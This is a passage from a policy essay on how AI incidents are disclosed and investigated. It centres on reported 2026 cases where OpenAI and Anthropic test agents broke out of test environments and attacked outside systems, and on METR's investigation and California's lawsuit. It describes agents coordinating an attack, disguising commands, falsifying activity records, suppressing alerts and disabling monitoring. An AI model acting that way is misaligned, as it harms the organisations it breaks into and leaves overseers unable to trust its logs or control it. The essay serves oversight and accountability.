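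The exclusion may be narrower than that. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and get around its controls, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Some agents did falsify parts of their activity records, but the state would still have had to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow's conclusion may therefore be right even if the exclusion didn't apply.

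The European reporting duty probably didn't cover most of the incident either, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. But about 5 percent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, so OpenAI arguably had to report those agents' part in it.

California's legislators had narrowed the law themselves. Their amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which often provide lessons without anyone being harmed.

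### What METR was allowed to investigate

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR is the evaluation organisation that the AI Security Institute also asked to review its own incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

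They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7 percent of the records, agents disguised one command as another, though only in small experiments. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but more than 90 percent of those already active on the board still joined in.

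METR's access was generous in some ways. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 unredacted records, including the agents' private reasoning, though most were missing a small amount of activity. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

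However, OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. They could therefore establish in great detail what the agents had done, but not whether managers should have stopped them.

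The investigation covered seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed. It had, because the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. The question was sensible, but its answer could move some of the blame from OpenAI to the test's designers. METR had also proposed asking how training produced the behaviour and how to correct it, but this investigation covered neither. In the British survey of commissioned research, the sponsor's control over the questions was the influence most closely linked to favourable conclusions.

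OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they note in the text every removal that was important to their conclusions. More worryingly, they write that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, even if the company isn't paying them.

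Many of the records were too long for a person to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators found no case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### How OpenAI responded

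OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR's was 91. OpenAI's report covered more of the company's own failings than METR's did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's admission that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

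OpenAI also admitted that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. It had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

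These admissions weaken the idea that companies will confess only to what outsiders can prove, because they are more damaging than anything in METR's report. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm it. Nobody outside the company has publicly established who knew what in May and June.

OpenAI then took steps that cost it time and money. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company restricted access to the research model behind the attack and began requiring monitoring of capable models' reasoning in tests and training where they use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

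This response was better than those to many of the government reports described earlier. OpenAI controlled the remedy, as the AI Security Institute did after its own incident. OpenAI also had a strong interest in acting because the agents had attacked it too, reading 956 stored secrets and gaining administrator-level access to part of its systems. It is harder to know how a company would respond to a finding that only outsiders were at risk.

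The new monitoring didn't end the problem. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

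OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about such attacks. No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

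The lawsuit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it doesn't depend on SB 53, which required no report. It could also produce a binding remedy. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems, secure its test environments, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

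The civil penalties might matter less than an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably cost the company more. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $200,000, at $2,500 per violation. The state could reach a much larger figure by counting violations differently.

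A lawsuit can also make other companies less candid. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the figure of 80 incidents and the October report about disabled monitoring. A rival's lawyers might conclude that writing less down is safer. That would be a reason to require disclosure rather than to shield OpenAI from the consequences of what it disclosed.

### Can companies be trusted to disclose their own failures?

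Anthropic also disclosed incidents that reflected badly on its products. In July it said that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered three outside organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The count later rose to four. In September Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, concluding that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

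That conclusion is more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. But Anthropic had chosen the evidence and the investigators, and OpenAI's disclosure a few days earlier had made an admission less damaging. The people whose systems had been entered might also have gone public first.

Voluntary disclosure has already proved incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to another incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. KQED points out that companies that had announced no incidents by late July may still have had some.

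### Proposals for audits and an independent investigator

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. It has asked for compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch incidents that could breach another organisation's security, and for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. This is a real change for a company whose leaders opposed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047. But both measures would leave the monitoring to the company, and neither would by itself give an outsider the right to check it.

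SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 also included yearly audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to build expertise. The final law dropped the audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

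An audit might well have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its hacking tests, but this would have been less likely if the auditor could check only what the company had promised, and the promise didn't mention those tests. A yearly visit could easily have missed the episode, which took less than two months from the first signs of internet access to the attack. Even with an audit, someone inside the company would have needed the authority to stop a test within hours.

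METR has proposed that independent investigators look into the root causes of serious AI incidents. They would examine whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour involved and whether the company's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

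METR's experience shows why needing a company's permission is a problem. A commenter on a copy of its report on the forum LessWrong argued that companies should give investigators the access and editorial independence that America's transport accident board has, and that if they refuse, the law should compel them once an incident is severe enough. An investigator of AI incidents with similar access and independence could choose its own dates and questions, and interview managers as well as study the agents' records.

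A body that investigates AI incidents would need people who understand the most advanced models, and most of them work for the companies under investigation or might want to. It would also have to protect trade secrets and details that could help attackers. Neither problem is unique to AI, but AI investigators may also have to rely on AI to read the evidence.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more gradual approach. They want California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents and to strengthen outside assessment of their models. They argue for starting with disclosure because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for flexible safety standards but a weaker one for letting companies keep quiet about break-ins, since regulators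 need those facts to write better rules.

A national investigator also faces political resistance. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models. The United States had no comprehensive AI law when Mission Local reported on the incident.

### One finding under two sets of rules

A hypothetical example shows what a published reply and outside checking would add. An engineer at an AI company discovers that agents can switch off the software that monitors them. The company runs its tests on ten computing clusters, and all ten have the weakness. We can assume the law requires the company to report this, although SB 53 might not.

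| Day | Reporting rule only | Published reply and outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The company sends officials a confidential report | The company sends officials a confidential report |
| 60 | Officials have read the report and have no further duty | An investigator publishes the finding and recommends protected monitoring on all ten clusters |
| 90 | The company owes nobody an answer | The company publishes a reply, accepting the recommendation and promising to finish by day 180 |
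| 180 | The company has fixed seven clusters and moved its engineers to another project | The company has fixed seven clusters and says the work is "substantially complete" |
| 210 | Nobody outside knows about the other three | An inspector tests all ten clusters and publishes a list of the three that failed |
| 365 | A yearly summary mentions one anonymous incident | The company has fixed the last three or has publicly explained why it won't |

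The company may have left the three clusters until last because they run its most valuable research, which monitoring slows down. Under the reporting rule, it would never have to defend that decision. A reply alone would help only a little, because "substantially complete" sounds like success, and Victoria's coroners often received even vaguer letters. The inspection reveals the gap in monitoring, much as the Northern Irish auditors checked departments' claims against their records.

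The inspector would have to test the clusters directly, because agents that can switch off monitoring may also be able to alter the logs. Even a full set of the company's records could then be inaccurate.

Even under the stronger rule, the company could publish a refusal to fix the last three clusters, accept the bad publicity and continue its research. To stop it, the state would need the power to demand safety measures, as the European Commission has, or a court order like the one Bonta is seeking against OpenAI.
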